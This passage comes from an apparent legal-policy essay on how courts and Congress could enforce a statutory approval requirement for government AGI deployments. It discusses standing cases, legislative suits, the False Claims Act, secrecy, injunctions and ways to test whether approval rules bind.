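If the project deployed a system without approval, someone might ask a court to stop it. That person would need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the deployment caused and a court could remedy. Objecting to an illegal deployment is not enough, even if Congress passes a law letting anyone sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a violation of a statute does not give people standing unless the violation also harms them.

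| Who might sue | Standing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose benefits the system cut off | Strong | The court might help only that person |
| A company that lost government work to the system | Fairly strong | It must link the loss to the deployment |
| Someone whose data the system searched | Strong if they can prove the search | The evidence may be secret |
| The House or the Senate | Uncertain | A majority must want to sue, and the law is unsettled |
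| A single member of Congress | Weak | The injury belongs to Congress as a whole |
| A citizen who fears AGI | Almost none | Everyone shares the same injury |

Individual legislators who sue usually fail because of *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). In that case, six members of Congress challenged a law that let the President cancel parts of spending bills after signing them. The Supreme Court held that they had lost some political power but had suffered no personal injury. It left open the possibility that legislators could sue if the defendant had completely nullified their votes. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit refused to apply that exception to 31 members who sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia, because Congress still had other ways to stop the bombing.

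A whole chamber has a better argument that it can sue. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House sue over money President Trump had moved to the border wall, reasoning that he had taken away the House's power to block spending. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside after he left office and the dispute ended, so it is no longer binding. If the President's party controlled both chambers, neither would be likely to sue.

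Courts are especially reluctant to intervene in war. PolitiFact (2026) notes that they have repeatedly declined to decide whether the War Powers Resolution is constitutional. In the lawsuit that Hurowitz reported, the Iranian American group NIAC Action took a different approach by suing on behalf of people with a more personal stake than members of Congress have. It asked a federal court in September to declare the Iran war illegal.

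H.Con.Res. 86 might help such a case. Anderson points out that some judges have refused to hear disputes over war until Congress and the President reached a "constitutional impasse", and a vote by both chambers is evidence of one. After an unapproved AGI deployment, Congress could pass a concurrent resolution stating that it had not approved the deployment. This would not be a legislative veto, because the original statute would already forbid the deployment and the resolution would serve only as evidence to the court that Congress objected.

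Drafters should also say clearly who may sue. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion of the foreign aid it wanted to cancel. The Court thought the 1974 law, which lets the Comptroller General sue over withheld money, probably prevented aid groups from suing under the general law on agency procedure. An AGI statute that named one official to enforce it might unintentionally prevent anyone else from suing.

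A statute could also require the project's contractors to certify, as a condition of payment, that a deployment had approval. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knew the certificate was false could sue the company on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The Supreme Court has accepted standing for such suits since 2000. But the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss them, and some judges doubt whether private people may bring them.

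### Secrecy and delay

A person who does not know about a deployment cannot sue over it, and suspicion is rarely enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they thought the government was probably recording their conversations with clients and sources. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing because they could not prove their conversations were being recorded. Four months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how extensive the surveillance was.

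An AGI project would be even harder to watch if a system only did research or advised officials. Someone denied a security clearance might never learn that an AI system had recommended the denial. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends a case. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the project to keep tamper-resistant records of every system it runs and giving outside inspectors direct access to those records. Without such records, the committees would depend on the people who broke the rule to report it.

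If someone with standing did find out, a judge could issue a temporary order within days, telling officials to stop using the system until the court hears the case. But the government can appeal just as fast. In 2019, environmental groups and people who lived near the border sued over the use of transferred defence money for the border wall, and a judge blocked it. That July, the Supreme Court suspended the order during the appeals. The government kept building for another year and a half, until a new President stopped it.

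Judges also defer to the military on what it needs. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had imposed to protect whales from the navy's sonar training, mainly because it gave great weight to the navy's account of what its crews needed. Officials running an AGI project would make a similar argument about a system that defended military networks, and few judges would feel able to contradict them.

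Even a plaintiff who wins might get little relief, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to limit most injunctions to what the people suing need. A court could therefore order officials to decide one person's benefits claim by hand and leave the system running for everyone else. Judges can probably still set aside an agency's whole decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that law does not cover the President's own acts. So the statute should forbid the project to deploy the system, rather than forbid the President to order its deployment.

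A court also could not repair some harms. A judge could order the project to stop a system from working on its successor, but the researchers would keep what they had learned, and copies might already exist elsewhere.

### What would settle whether approval rules bind

The record is hard to interpret because a rule that works well leaves little evidence: a President who expects Congress to refuse may never ask. Counting failed resolutions therefore understates Congress's power, and counting approvals may overstate it, since officials tend to ask for what they expect to get.

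A better test would be a case in which a statute plainly barred the executive branch from acting without a new law, the President publicly wanted to act, Congress refused to pass one, and observers could check what the executive branch did next. The Colombia agreement and the Guantánamo limits come closest, and in both the President largely obeyed. Neither involved a secret technology that the President already controlled.

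If an AGI project had to submit its plans to Congress, researchers could later compare its first proposals with the systems it deployed. Frequent withdrawals or added safeguards before a vote would suggest that the requirement was working, even if Congress never rejected anything.

Congress could first test an approval requirement on arms sales. If it adopted Giroti's proposal for some countries and kept the present rule for others, it could compare how often Presidents declared emergencies for each group. A sharp rise for the countries whose sales needed approval would mean that Presidents had mostly responded to the new rule by using the emergency exception.
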